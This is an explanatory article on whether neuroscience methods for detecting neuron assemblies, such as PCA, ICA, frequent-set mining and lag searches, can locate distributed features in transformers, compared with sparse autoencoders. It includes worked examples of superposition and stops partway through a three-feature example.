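# Can neuroscience methods for finding neuron assemblies locate distributed features in transformers?

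## Neuron assemblies and distributed features

In neuroscience, an assembly is a group of neurons that tend to be active together, an idea Donald Hebb introduced in 1949. Neuroscientists now search recordings of brain activity for assemblies with statistical methods, often principal component analysis (PCA) followed by independent component analysis (ICA). Interpretability researchers face a similar problem with transformers, the artificial neural networks behind today's language models. They want to know which properties of a text a transformer represents and where, and many of these properties, or features, seem to be spread over a large number of the network's simple units. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the transformer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions, but the neuroscientists' methods are also an obvious thing to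 try. Assemblies and distributed features are roughly the same kind of thing, and the differences between them partly determine how well those methods could work.

### What counts as an assembly

Hebb's idea of an assembly was primarily about the connections between neurons. He proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger, so neurons that often fire together come to excite one another. *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues, 2011) explains that activity in some members should therefore activate the whole group, which is called pattern completion. Hebb also expected activity to keep circulating in the group after the stimulus ended. One assembly could then trigger the next in what he called a phase sequence. According to *The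 Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, he meant this sequence to be the basis of a train of thought.

Electrodes record spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons send), not wiring, so today's working definition keeps the co-activity and drops most of the rest. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and "reader" neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, write that Hebb left the timescale open and that recent work has mostly converged on neurons that fire together within a few dozen milliseconds at most. Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, describe less agreement. Neuroscientists have used "assembly" for spikes that coincide to the millisecond, for fixed sequences in which each neuron fires at its own delay, and for slow joint rises in firing rate, so a claim that neurons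 form an assembly is incomplete without a timescale. Russo and Durstewitz therefore estimated the timescale from the data. In one set of rat recordings, they found assemblies with a precision anywhere from about 10 milliseconds to 1.5 seconds, depending on the brain area. The precision was mostly 15 to 50 milliseconds in the entorhinal cortex and mostly 120 to 700 milliseconds in the anterior cingulate cortex.

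Some researchers think co-activity alone is not enough to call a group of neurons an assembly. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* avoids the word "assembly" for groups defined only by firing in the same time bins, because Hebb's groups were strongly interconnected and had a role in behaviour. Pompili and colleagues call groups "candidate" assemblies until there is evidence that other neurons respond to the group as a group. They looked for such "reader" neurons by recording from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala of rats at the same time, and found 347 pairs in which an amygdala neuron reliably fired 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal candidate. The readers responded more strongly than the separate effects of the members would predict, which is decent evidence that the grouping matters to the brain and is not just a product of the statistical analysis.

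Assemblies also overlap. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues found that those in rat cortex and hippocampus typically share neurons. In *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket*, Londei, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings from the frontal cortex of macaques, looking only at the spikes a neuron fired in synchrony with a given assembly. They found that the same neuron could help to encode different variables in different assemblies. Some neurons that carried no information about the task when analysed alone did carry some when analysed as part of an assembly.

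### Units and features in a transformer

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between positions. Feed-forward layers, or MLPs (for "multi-layer perceptron"), work on each position separately. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, slightly simplified and with the attention layer left out, an MLP turns the residual vector *h* into a new one in two steps:

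*a* = σ(*W*_in · norm(*h*) + *b*_in)

*h*_new = *h* + *W*_out · *a* + *b*_out

Here norm rescales the vector, the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones to near zero. The entries of *a* are the MLP neurons, each with one activation value per token.

Features are harder to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions, including one based on concepts that humans can understand. They preferred a slightly circular one, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognize. Researchers agree more about how networks represent features. On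 the usual hypothesis, each feature *i* has a direction *W*ᵢ in the space of activations, and the network represents several features at once as the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where *x*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present. This sum is linear in the *x*ᵢ, but each *x*ᵢ can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text.

A feature represented by a single neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis, and some neurons do seem to represent a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues studied seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found one neuron that responds to French text and another that responds to six unrelated phrases. Neurons like the second are called polysemantic, and they are common in language models.

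Neuroscientists call a similar property mixed selectivity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, define it as consistent activity that depends on two or more statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if the neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its responses to each variable (their example is a neuron that responds to praise both in an email and in speech). It is nonlinear if no such sum describes its activity, as with a neuron that fires only when a particular cue appears in a particular context. Tye and colleagues argue that neurons that respond to only one variable are the exception in the cortex and occur mainly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave.

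He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that neuroscientists consider mixed selectivity useful to the brain, because nonlinear mixing spreads the possible situations over more dimensions and so lets a single downstream neuron tell more of them apart. Interpretability researchers mostly consider polysemanticity a nuisance. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, use "mixed selectivity" for both, but the two concepts aren't quite the same. A neuron that fires only for one cue in one context is a standard example of nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet an interpretability researcher could fairly call it monosemantic, with "this cue in this context" as its one feature. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the label depends on what one counts as a single feature.

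### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

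Suppose the pentagon's five directions are evenly spaced and of length 1, and only feature A is present, with value 1. Measuring the activity along each direction (by taking the dot product) gives 1 for A, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. The last four numbers are interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes the interference, but also shrinks A to 0.69. Now suppose that C, two places along from A, is also present. The readings for A and C both fall to 0.19, while B, which sits between them and is absent, reads 0.62. After the same correction, B is the only feature left. Superposition is worthwhile only if such errors are rare, which is why it needs sparse features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the conditions as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than neurons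 and far fewer neurons than features.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition, because a rotation alone can make it respond to several features. Take two neurons and two features, one along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there are as many dimensions as features and the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. The paper therefore defines superposition by the feature directions rather than the neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still be able to read each feature back to within some tolerance.

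The same caution applies to evidence for superposition in brains. Klindt and colleagues scored directions by how similar the images that most excite them are. In an image-recognition network, directions that combine several neurons scored higher than single neurons, and the result largely held in three sets of recordings from the visual system. They take this as a hint that the brain uses superposition. It may be, but these directions would also score higher if the features were rotated relative to the neurons without overlapping.

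For anyone borrowing methods, the biggest conceptual gap between the fields is probably how many features each assumes. Neuroscientists who reduce a recording to its underlying factors generally assume, as He and colleagues note, that there are fewer factors than neurons, while sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that there are more features than neurons.

### Translating between the fields

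Assembly methods usually start from a table with a row for each neuron, a column for each time bin (a short slice of the recording) and a spike count as each entry. A transformer's activations can be arranged in a table with the same layout.

| Brain recording | Transformer | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | MLP neuron or residual-stream coordinate | Residual coordinates are not neurons |
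| Time bin | Token position | A token has no duration |
| Spike count | Activation value | Activations can be negative |
| Assembly | Group of neurons or direction | A direction may have no clear-cut members |

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix of weights, so one can rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into the weights without changing what the network computes. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters (after adjusting its normalization step, which depends slightly on the coordinates), and its performance barely changed. MLP neurons can't be rotated this way, because σ acts on each of them separately. That gives some reason to expect features to line up with MLP neurons, but doesn't guarantee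 that they will.

In practice, the residual coordinates aren't perfectly interchangeable either. In a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. The three researchers tentatively attribute these outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales updates separately for each coordinate. Models trained with a random rotation between the stream and the layers performed just as well and had no such outliers in the stream. Someone using a method that looks for large variance could easily mistake these coordinates for something meaningful.

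Negative values cause a different problem. A neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes, so belonging to an assembly naturally means firing more when the assembly is active. In a transformer, residual coordinates go negative as readily as positive, and MLP neurons can dip slightly below zero with the smooth σ that Gurnee and colleagues' models use. A unit may therefore contribute to a feature by decreasing.

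A transformer unit produces exactly one value per token, so it has no firing rate. "Active together" most naturally means active on the same token, so researchers usually don't have to choose a bin width, the problem Russo and Durstewitz built their method around. But some features belong to a whole passage, such as its being in French, and for these Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over many tokens. Like a wider time bin, this averaging blurs differences, so a feature for French nouns and one for French verbs become hard to tell apart.

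Transformers are easier to record and manipulate than brains. Londei and colleagues recorded through 16 electrodes, and most of the assemblies they found were pairs because they had so few neurons to choose from. Pompili and colleagues explain that neuroscientists still cannot silence an arbitrary set of neurons at just the moments when an assembly is active. With access to a transformer's weights, a researcher can record every unit on every token of as much text as the budget allows, then run the same text again with some of the units altered. But the true features of a trained network are usually unknown, as Shi and colleagues stress, and recording more units does not show whether a proposed feature is the right one.

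### Three meanings of "locate"

Locating an assembly or a feature can mean identifying the neurons that belong to it, finding its direction, or determining when it is active. In the simplest case, finding one of these also gives the other two. If four neurons fire together, belong to no other group and contribute equally, then knowing which neurons they are determines the direction, and the group is active whenever they fire together.

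Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues say that earlier PCA-based methods could track the activity of neuron assemblies but not identify the neurons in them. Even the tracking failed when assemblies shared neurons. In a simulation of 20 neurons with two assemblies of five, two neurons belonged to both assemblies, and the principal components no longer separated the two assemblies' activity.

A list of members is even less informative under superposition. The five features of the pentagon all use the same two dimensions, so their lists are nearly identical and only the weights differ. In the residual stream, such a list is hardly meaningful. A feature pointing in a random direction there puts about 1/√*d* of its length into each of the *d* coordinates, or roughly 3% when *d* is 1,280, and a rotation that leaves the network's behaviour unchanged would change all of these shares. The sensible things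 to look for are the feature's direction and the tokens on which it is active.

Even with the right direction for a feature, a method can pick out the wrong tokens. In the pentagon, someone who knew all five directions exactly and read them off in the simple way described above would still report B whenever A and C occurred together.

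## How assemblies are found in spike trains

A standard procedure uses PCA to estimate how many assemblies a recording contains, then ICA to work out what each one looks like. Neuroscientists developed it over several years. *Principal component analysis of ensemble recordings reveals cell assemblies* (Peyrache, Benchenane and colleagues, 2009) described a quick statistical test for the number of patterns. In 2011, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues worked on telling apart assemblies that share neurons. *Detecting cell assemblies in large neuronal populations* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Ribeiro and Tort, 2013) used simulated spike trains to compare three methods based on PCA and ICA, and combined features of them into one framework.

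### From spike times to correlations

The procedure starts from the table of spike counts described above, with *n* rows for the neurons and *B* columns for the time bins. Bin width is partly a matter of judgement. Peyrache and colleagues used 100 milliseconds, while *Flexibility of functional neuronal assemblies supports human memory*, which applied the procedure to recordings from patients, used 25. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* used 10, roughly the time a signal takes to cross the depth of a rat's auditory cortex. The same study also tried other widths and found fewer but larger groups with wider bins.

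Next comes z-scoring, which means subtracting each neuron's average count and dividing by its standard deviation:

*z*ᵢ(*t*) = (*s*ᵢ(*t*) − mean of *s*ᵢ) / (standard deviation of *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the spike count of neuron *i* in bin *t*. Without this step, the neurons that fire most would dominate the later analysis. The step also gives a large value to a spike from a neuron that rarely fires. A neuron that fires a single spike in 1% of bins scores about 10 when it fires, while one that does so in half of them scores 1.

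If *Z* is the table of z-scores, the correlation matrix is *C* = *ZZ*ᵀ/*B*. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the Pearson correlation between neurons *i* and *j*, so its diagonal entries are all 1. Only spikes in the same bin count towards a correlation, so reordering the bins (the columns of *Z*) would not change the result.

### Counting assemblies with eigenvalues

PCA breaks *C* down into *n* orthogonal eigenvectors, called principal components. Each is a direction defined by one weight per neuron, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the z-scored activity along that direction. Each neuron's z-scored activity has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to *n* and average 1.

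If all the neurons fired independently and the recording never ended, every eigenvalue would be exactly 1. In a real recording, chance correlations push some of them up and others down. Vladimir Marčenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 how far this goes. When *n* and *B* are large and the neurons are independent, the eigenvalues lie between

λ_min = (1 − √(*n*/*B*))² and λ_max = (1 + √(*n*/*B*))²

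Peyrache and colleagues keep the components with eigenvalues above the Marčenko-Pastur bound, λ_max, and treat the rest as noise. The bound holds only if the recording has more time bins than neurons, as recordings usually do.

With 32 neurons and 8,000 bins of 20 milliseconds, which is under three minutes of recording, *n*/*B* is 0.004, its square root is 0.063, and the bound is 1.063², or 1.13. If four of the neurons have a correlation of 0.1 with one another and all other pairs are independent, the direction that weights these four equally has an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, because each neuron adds its own variance and its correlations with the three others. This is well above 1.13, so the procedure detects the assembly.

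More generally, *m* neurons that all have correlation *r* with one another produce an eigenvalue of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, so a large group can stand out even when no pair in it does. Twenty neurons with correlations of 0.02 give 1.38, even though a correlation that small is hard to tell from chance in 8,000 bins. This is encouraging for finding widely distributed features. Small groups are harder to find, since a single pair with a correlation of 0.1 gives only 1.1, and whether that exceeds the bound depends on sampling noise. Shorter recordings also raise the bound. With 800 bins it is 1.44, and the four-neuron assembly becomes easy to miss.

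Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues used simulations in 2011 to test whether the number of eigenvalues above the bound equals the number of assemblies. They used the same 32 neurons and 8,000 bins. Each neuron fired about one spike per bin at random, but in 0.5% of the bins the four neurons in an assembly all rose to between six and nine spikes. One assembly produced one eigenvalue above the bound, and three assemblies produced three.

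They then simulated 40 neurons with up to ten separate assemblies of four and varied how strongly the members fired. The method counted the assemblies correctly whenever members fired at least five spikes per bin during an activation, and undercounted them when members fired fewer. The formulas give about the same limit. At five spikes, the correlation between two members is about 0.07 and the eigenvalue is about 1.22, above the bound of 1.15 for 40 neurons. At four spikes, the eigenvalue is about 1.13, which is below the bound. Longer recordings and more frequent activations both allowed the method to work at lower firing rates.

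The small eigenvalues also help to estimate how many neurons belong to assemblies. In these simulations, the number of eigenvalues outside the two bounds matched the number of neurons in assemblies, provided that the assemblies were active strongly enough. For a group of *m* neurons with equal correlations *r*, this is because the group produces one large eigenvalue and *m* − 1 small ones of 1 − *r*. In the example with a correlation of 0.1, the small ones are 0.9, just above the lower bound of 0.88, so one could be confident that an assembly was there but not of its size.

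With real data, the largest eigenvalue of a finite recording fluctuates around λ_max even when the neurons are independent, so Peyrache and colleagues allowed a margin of *n*^(−2/3), or about 0.1 for 30 neurons. In the example, this raises the threshold from 1.13 to 1.23, which the assembly's eigenvalue still exceeds. Spike counts in short bins are mostly zeros, which might violate the formula's assumptions, so they also tested the bounds by shuffling each neuron's bins separately. Shuffling keeps each neuron's distribution of counts but destroys any coordination, and all the eigenvalues then fell within the bounds. In unshuffled recordings of 30 to 50 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of rats, they found up to five or six components above the upper bound. These components are not necessarily assemblies, because anything that makes neurons fire non-independently can produce an eigenvalue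 above the bound.

The procedure also always reports fewer assemblies than neurons, however many assemblies there really are. The eigenvalues add up to *n* and none is negative, so at most *n*/λ_max of them can exceed λ_max. In the example with 32 neurons, this limits the number of assemblies to 28.

### Why principal components mix assemblies

Principal components fail to separate assemblies that share neurons because the components have to be at right angles to one another, and the vectors for overlapping assemblies are not.

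*Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* illustrates this with eight simulated neurons in two groups of five, which have two neurons in common. Number the neurons so that the groups are

*a* = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0)

*b* = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)

If both groups are active equally often and equally strongly, the first principal component is roughly their sum. All eight neurons have positive weights, with those of the two shared neurons about twice as large. The second component is the difference between the groups, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1), which gives the shared neurons zero weight. Neither component matches a single assembly, because the first rises when either assembly is active, and the second rises for one and falls for the other.

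PCA does find the plane in which the two assemblies lie. Adding the components gives a multiple of *a*, and subtracting them gives a multiple of *b*. The remaining task is to find the right directions within that plane.

Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues (2011) solved this by drawing each neuron as an arrow in this plane, or in a space of more dimensions if there are more assemblies, using its weights on the significant components as coordinates. Neurons that belong only to the same assembly point in nearly the same direction, and those with no assembly in common are roughly at right angles. Neurons shared between assemblies point in between. A clustering algorithm uses the angles to group the neurons, and the average arrow of the neurons exclusive to an assembly gives that assembly's direction. In a simulation with 25 neurons, the method correctly identified three assemblies even though one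 neuron belonged to all three. In a recording of 56 neurons from a rat exploring new objects, it found three assemblies, two of which had members in both the hippocampus and the somatosensory cortex.

The weak point is the averaging, which requires every assembly to have some neurons that no other assembly uses. That may be reasonable for assemblies of a few neurons each. In the pentagon described above, five features use the same two dimensions, so no feature would have a dimension of its own to average.

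### How ICA separates them

ICA can separate assemblies that share neurons. It starts from the same plane but chooses directions by how the activity along them is distributed. Researchers usually project the z-scores onto the significant components, which reduces the *n* series to as many as there are assemblies, and then rescale each series to a variance of 1. An algorithm, often FastICA, then searches for the rotation that makes the series as independent and as far from Gaussian (the bell curve) as possible.

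In the eight-neuron example, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the activity of the two assemblies over time. Without noise, the first principal component follows *s*₁ + *s*₂ and the second follows *s*₁ − *s*₂. Rescaling the components and then rotating them by 45 degrees recovers *s*₁ and *s*₂ exactly.

PCA cannot find this rotation, because once the series have the same variance and no correlation, every rotation of them does too. ICA finds it by using the shape of the distribution. An assembly that is active in 0.5% of bins has a very lopsided distribution, with almost all values the same and a few far away. Excess kurtosis, one measure of this, is 0 for a Gaussian and about 195 for a signal that is on in 0.5% of bins and off in the rest. An equal mixture of two such signals has half as much, so the distribution is furthest from Gaussian when the two assemblies are fully separated. If the activity of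 the assemblies were Gaussian, every rotation would give the same distribution and ICA could not separate them.

In the simulation with eight neurons, ICA recovered both groups. Peter, Durstewitz and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse convolutional coding for neuronal ensemble identification*, similarly summarize the 2013 comparison as showing that PCA can merge two assemblies into one component and give shared neurons too little weight, whereas ICA identifies the shared neurons correctly. They add that ICA can still give some neurons negative weights, which are awkward to interpret.

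The eight-neuron example shows one way negative weights arise. A direction that responds to the first assembly and ignores the second has weights in the proportions (1, 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4). When only the second assembly is active, its two shared neurons contribute 1.2 and its other three contribute −1.2, for a total of zero. The negative weights only correct for the overlap between the assemblies. The last three neurons don't fire less when the first assembly is active, so it would be wrong to interpret them as inhibited members of it.

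### Naming members and measuring activity

ICA gives every neuron a weight in every assembly, so listing an assembly's members requires a cutoff, and there is no agreed way to choose one. *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns* repeated the analysis on shuffled spike trains and counted a neuron as a member if its weight was more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of the shuffled weights. Pompili and colleagues used Otsu's method, which splits the absolute values of the weights into a high group and a low group that are as distinct as possible. *Emerging many-to-one weighted mapping in hippocampus-amygdala network underlies memory formation* required a weight more than two standard deviations from the mean weight in that assembly.

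This last rule limits the size of an assembly. Suppose that *k* of the *n* neurons have equal weights and the others have weights of zero. The *k* neurons then exceed the cutoff only if they make up less than a fifth of the total. With 32 neurons, the rule finds every member of an assembly of six but no members of an assembly of seven. This may seldom matter in brain recordings, because most assemblies there seem to consist of a few neurons with high weights. In a transformer, however, the rule would find no members for a feature spread evenly over a third of the MLP neurons.

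Measuring when an assembly is active does not require a list of members. If *w* is the assembly's list of weights, scaled to length 1, its activation strength in bin *t* is

*A*(*t*) = *z*(*t*)ᵀ*Pz*(*t*), with *P* = *ww*ᵀ

This formula is the square of the weighted sum of the z-scores. A single neuron firing hard could make it large, so researchers usually set the diagonal of *P* to zero, which leaves only products of z-scores from two different neurons. For example, if one neuron in an assembly of four with weights of 0.5 each has a z-score of 6 and the others have z-scores of 0, the full formula gives 9 and the version without the diagonal gives 0. If all four have z-scores of 3, the version without the diagonal gives 27.

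Peyrache and colleagues devised this measure to study sleep, using principal components as the weights. They extracted components from activity recorded while rats learned rules in a maze, then tracked the same components in the sleep before and after. Activation was stronger in the sleep afterwards and came in short bursts. For the strongest components, 1% of the bins accounted for up to half of the difference in activation between the two periods. Earlier methods could not have shown these bursts because they compared correlations over a whole period of sleep.

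The formula multiplies z-scores in pairs, so four members far below their averages score as high as four members equally far above them. This matters less for brains than for transformers, because spike counts are mostly near zero and can't fall far. Residual stream coordinates can fall well below their averages, so the formula couldn't distinguish two features that point in opposite directions, like the pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The plain weighted sum, without squaring, avoids this problem.

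Neuroscientists still use PCA and ICA in much this form. In *Flexible goal learning involves coordinated population activity*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus and orbitofrontal cortex of five rats learning new reward locations every day. To follow assemblies during learning, they used 20-millisecond bins, the Marčenko-Pastur bound, FastICA and the activation formula with the diagonal set to zero. They counted an assembly as active when its strength peaked above 5. An assembly of four equally weighted neurons, all firing equally far above their averages, crosses this threshold when each neuron's z-score is about 1.3. They also excluded the bins around sharp-wave ripples, when many hippocampal neurons fire in a burst, because the bursts could have contaminated the assemblies.

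### Clustering whole patterns

PCA and ICA treat the activity in each bin as a sum to which several assemblies can contribute at once. Other methods make different assumptions. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) compared several of these methods on simulated recordings.

An alternative is to group the bins rather than the neurons. If an assembly is active in many bins, the activity in those bins should be similar. In *Scalable and accurate method for neuronal ensemble detection in spiking neural networks*, Herzog, Morales and colleagues (2021) reduce each bin to a list of the neurons that fired and discard bins with fewer than three active neurons. They use PCA only to condense each list to six numbers before measuring the distances between bins.

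Their algorithm then looks for bins that could be cluster centres. A good centre has many similar bins close by and is far from any bin in a denser neighbourhood. Every other bin joins the cluster of the nearest centre. To find each cluster's core members, the algorithm correlates each neuron's firing with the times when the cluster is active, and compares the result with the correlations from 5,000 random shuffles of those times. Finally, it discards clusters that have fewer than three core members or whose core members are less correlated with one another than neurons in the recording generally are.

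The method assigns each time bin to at most one ensemble, though a neuron can belong to several. Herzog and colleagues validated it on simulated data that also had at most one active ensemble per bin, so the good results do not show how it performs when ensembles are active at the same time. This is probably a serious mismatch for transformers, where a token can be in French, part of a question and the name of a city all at once. Ten features that can each be present or absent independently can produce 1,024 combinations, and a method that puts each token in a single cluster has to treat these as separate patterns or merge some of them.

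### Mining for frequent sets

*Finding neural assemblies with frequent item set mining* (Picado-Muiño, Borgelt and colleagues, 2013) borrows a technique retailers use to find products that customers often buy together. Neurons replace products, and time bins replace customers. The "support" of a set of neurons is the number of bins in which all of them fire, and the aim is to find every set whose support reaches a chosen minimum.

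100 neurons form about 10³⁰ sets, too many to check one by one. But adding a neuron to a set can never increase its support, so if neurons 1 and 2 fire together too rarely, the search can skip every larger set that contains both. Item set mining visits each set at most once. An older method called Accretion also built up groups one neuron at a time, but it kept track of the order in which neurons joined, so it could reach the same group of four in 24 ways.

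The harder problem is the number of statistical tests. One hundred neurons contain 3,921,225 groups of four, so testing each group at the 1% level would produce about 39,000 false assemblies even if all the neurons were independent. Picado-Muiño and colleagues found that stricter conditions on individual groups did not help much, so they pool all the groups with the same number of neurons and test patterns by size, which requires far fewer tests. The method still outputs a list of specific groups. In their simulations, it suppressed most false discoveries while detecting real synchrony well.

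The approach needs no assumption about sums or Gaussian distributions, and it tests for coordination among whole groups rather than inferring it from pairs. But it treats each neuron as either firing or silent, and a bin counts as an occurrence of a set only if every neuron in the set fires. This is a strict requirement for large assemblies. If each of ten members fires independently in 80% of activations, all ten fire together in only 11% of them, although smaller subsets will turn up more often. To use the method on a transformer, one would also have to decide when a unit counts as active. This might be easy for an MLP neuron with a single clear bump of positive activation, but a residual coordinate that varies smoothly around zero has no obvious cutoff.

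### Searching over time lags

All the methods described so far look for neurons that fire in the same bin. If one neuron always fires 60 milliseconds after another, their spikes never fall in the same 20-millisecond bin, and the correlation matrix does not show the relationship. Bins of 100 milliseconds would put about 40% of the spike pairs in the same bin, but lose the order in which the neurons fired. Peter and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 20 simulated neurons, ten of which took part in three repeating sequences. Neither PCA nor ICA recovered any of them.

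Russo and Durstewitz's algorithm searches for the delay between neurons' spikes as well as for the neurons that form an assembly. *Integration of rate and phase codes by hippocampal cell-assemblies supports flexible encoding* describes the algorithm as starting with every possible pair of neurons. For each pair, the algorithm finds the delay at which the two neurons most often fire one after the other, and tests whether this happens more often than chance would predict. Each pair that passes becomes a new series, which records when the two neurons fire at that delay. The algorithm then tests this series against each remaining neuron in the same way, adds those that pass, and continues until no more neurons can join.

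The test corrects for slow drifts in firing rate, which could make neurons look coordinated when they aren't. Researchers run the search at several bin widths. Neighbouring widths can pick up the same assembly, and *Phasic dopamine reinforces distinct striatal stimulus encoding in the olfactory tubercle* used a version that keeps only the width with the lowest *p*-value for each pair.

*Connecting the dots in the zona incerta* (Londei, Arena and colleagues, 2023) applied this version to recordings from mice to study how the zona incerta, a small region below the thalamus, coordinates with 24 other areas. In one pair, a neuron in the visual part of the thalamus fired 60 milliseconds (two 30-millisecond bins) after a neuron in the zona incerta. In another, the zona incerta neuron fired 80 milliseconds (four 20-millisecond bins) after a neuron in the substantia nigra. Delays like these hint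 at the direction of information flow, which PCA and ICA cannot provide.

The method assumes that at least one pair in the assembly is detectable on its own and that the delays are fairly constant. Because it needs a detectable pair, it lacks an advantage of PCA, which can pool many correlations that are individually too weak to notice. Constant delays are a good assumption for some brain circuits, because signals take a roughly fixed time to travel from one region to another. In a transformer, a delay would be a number of tokens, and related words in a sentence can be almost any distance apart. A search for fixed delays might find stock phrases, but would probably miss most of the ways attention layers move information between positions.

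## What sparse dictionaries, PCA and ICA can recover in theory

PCA followed by ICA cannot find more assemblies than there are neurons, so even with unlimited data it would miss some of the features in a transformer that uses superposition. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by assuming that each feature is rarely active. How well they recover features depends on how rare the features are and which ones occur together.

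### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs come partly from neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the hypothesis that brains represent information with sparse signals. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images down into sparse sums of learned patterns, and these matched the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex surprisingly well. The general problem, called sparse dictionary learning, is to find a set of directions (the dictionary) for a large set of vectors, so that a sum of just a few directions approximates each vector.

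Classical algorithms search for the best sum separately for every vector, which takes too long for the activations of a language model. An SAE learns to compute the sum in one step. If *h* is an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token, then

*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc · *h* + *b*_enc)

*ĥ* = *W*_dec · *f* + *b*_dec

The first line is the encoder, and the entries of *f* are the latents' activations. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second line is the decoder, which uses the activations to rebuild *h*. Each latent has a row of *W*_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column of *W*_dec, which is its direction. The dictionary is usually overcomplete, with several times as many latents as *h* has dimensions.

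Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average, over many tokens, of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second, called the L1 penalty, is the total activation of the *m* latents. A larger λ gives sparser latents and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty uses the total activation, which changes smoothly with the weights. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but a small change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged, so gradient descent would have nothing to follow. However, an SAE could lower the total activation without making anything sparser by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. The penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose a single feature is present with strength 1,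 and a latent with activation *f* has exactly the right direction. The loss is then (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1.

Newer variants avoid this shrinkage by changing how the encoder produces zeros. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, averaging *k* per token, so complicated tokens can have more active latents than simple ones. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

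### The assumptions compared

PCA needs the true directions to be at right angles and to differ in variance. ICA needs them to be at right angles only after whitening, the rescaling step described earlier. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes ICA as a rotation of *m* whitened dimensions, which gives at most *m* directions.

| | PCA | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angles between directions | Right angles | Right angles after whitening | Any |
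| Number of directions | At most the number of dimensions | At most the number of dimensions | Chosen by the researcher |
| What marks out a feature | Large variance | A non-Gaussian distribution | Rare activity that helps reconstruction |

PCA's solution can also be computed exactly, and it is unique if all the variances differ. ICA and SAEs rely on a search that can stop at a local optimum. *A review of decomposition methods for brain states estimation* lists local optima and sensitivity to noise among ICA's practical problems.

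### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example that separates the methods has three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

*u*₁ = (0, 1), *u*₂ = (0.87, −0.5), *u*₃ = (−0.87, −0.5)

Exactly one feature is present at a time, always with strength 1, and each is present a third of the time.

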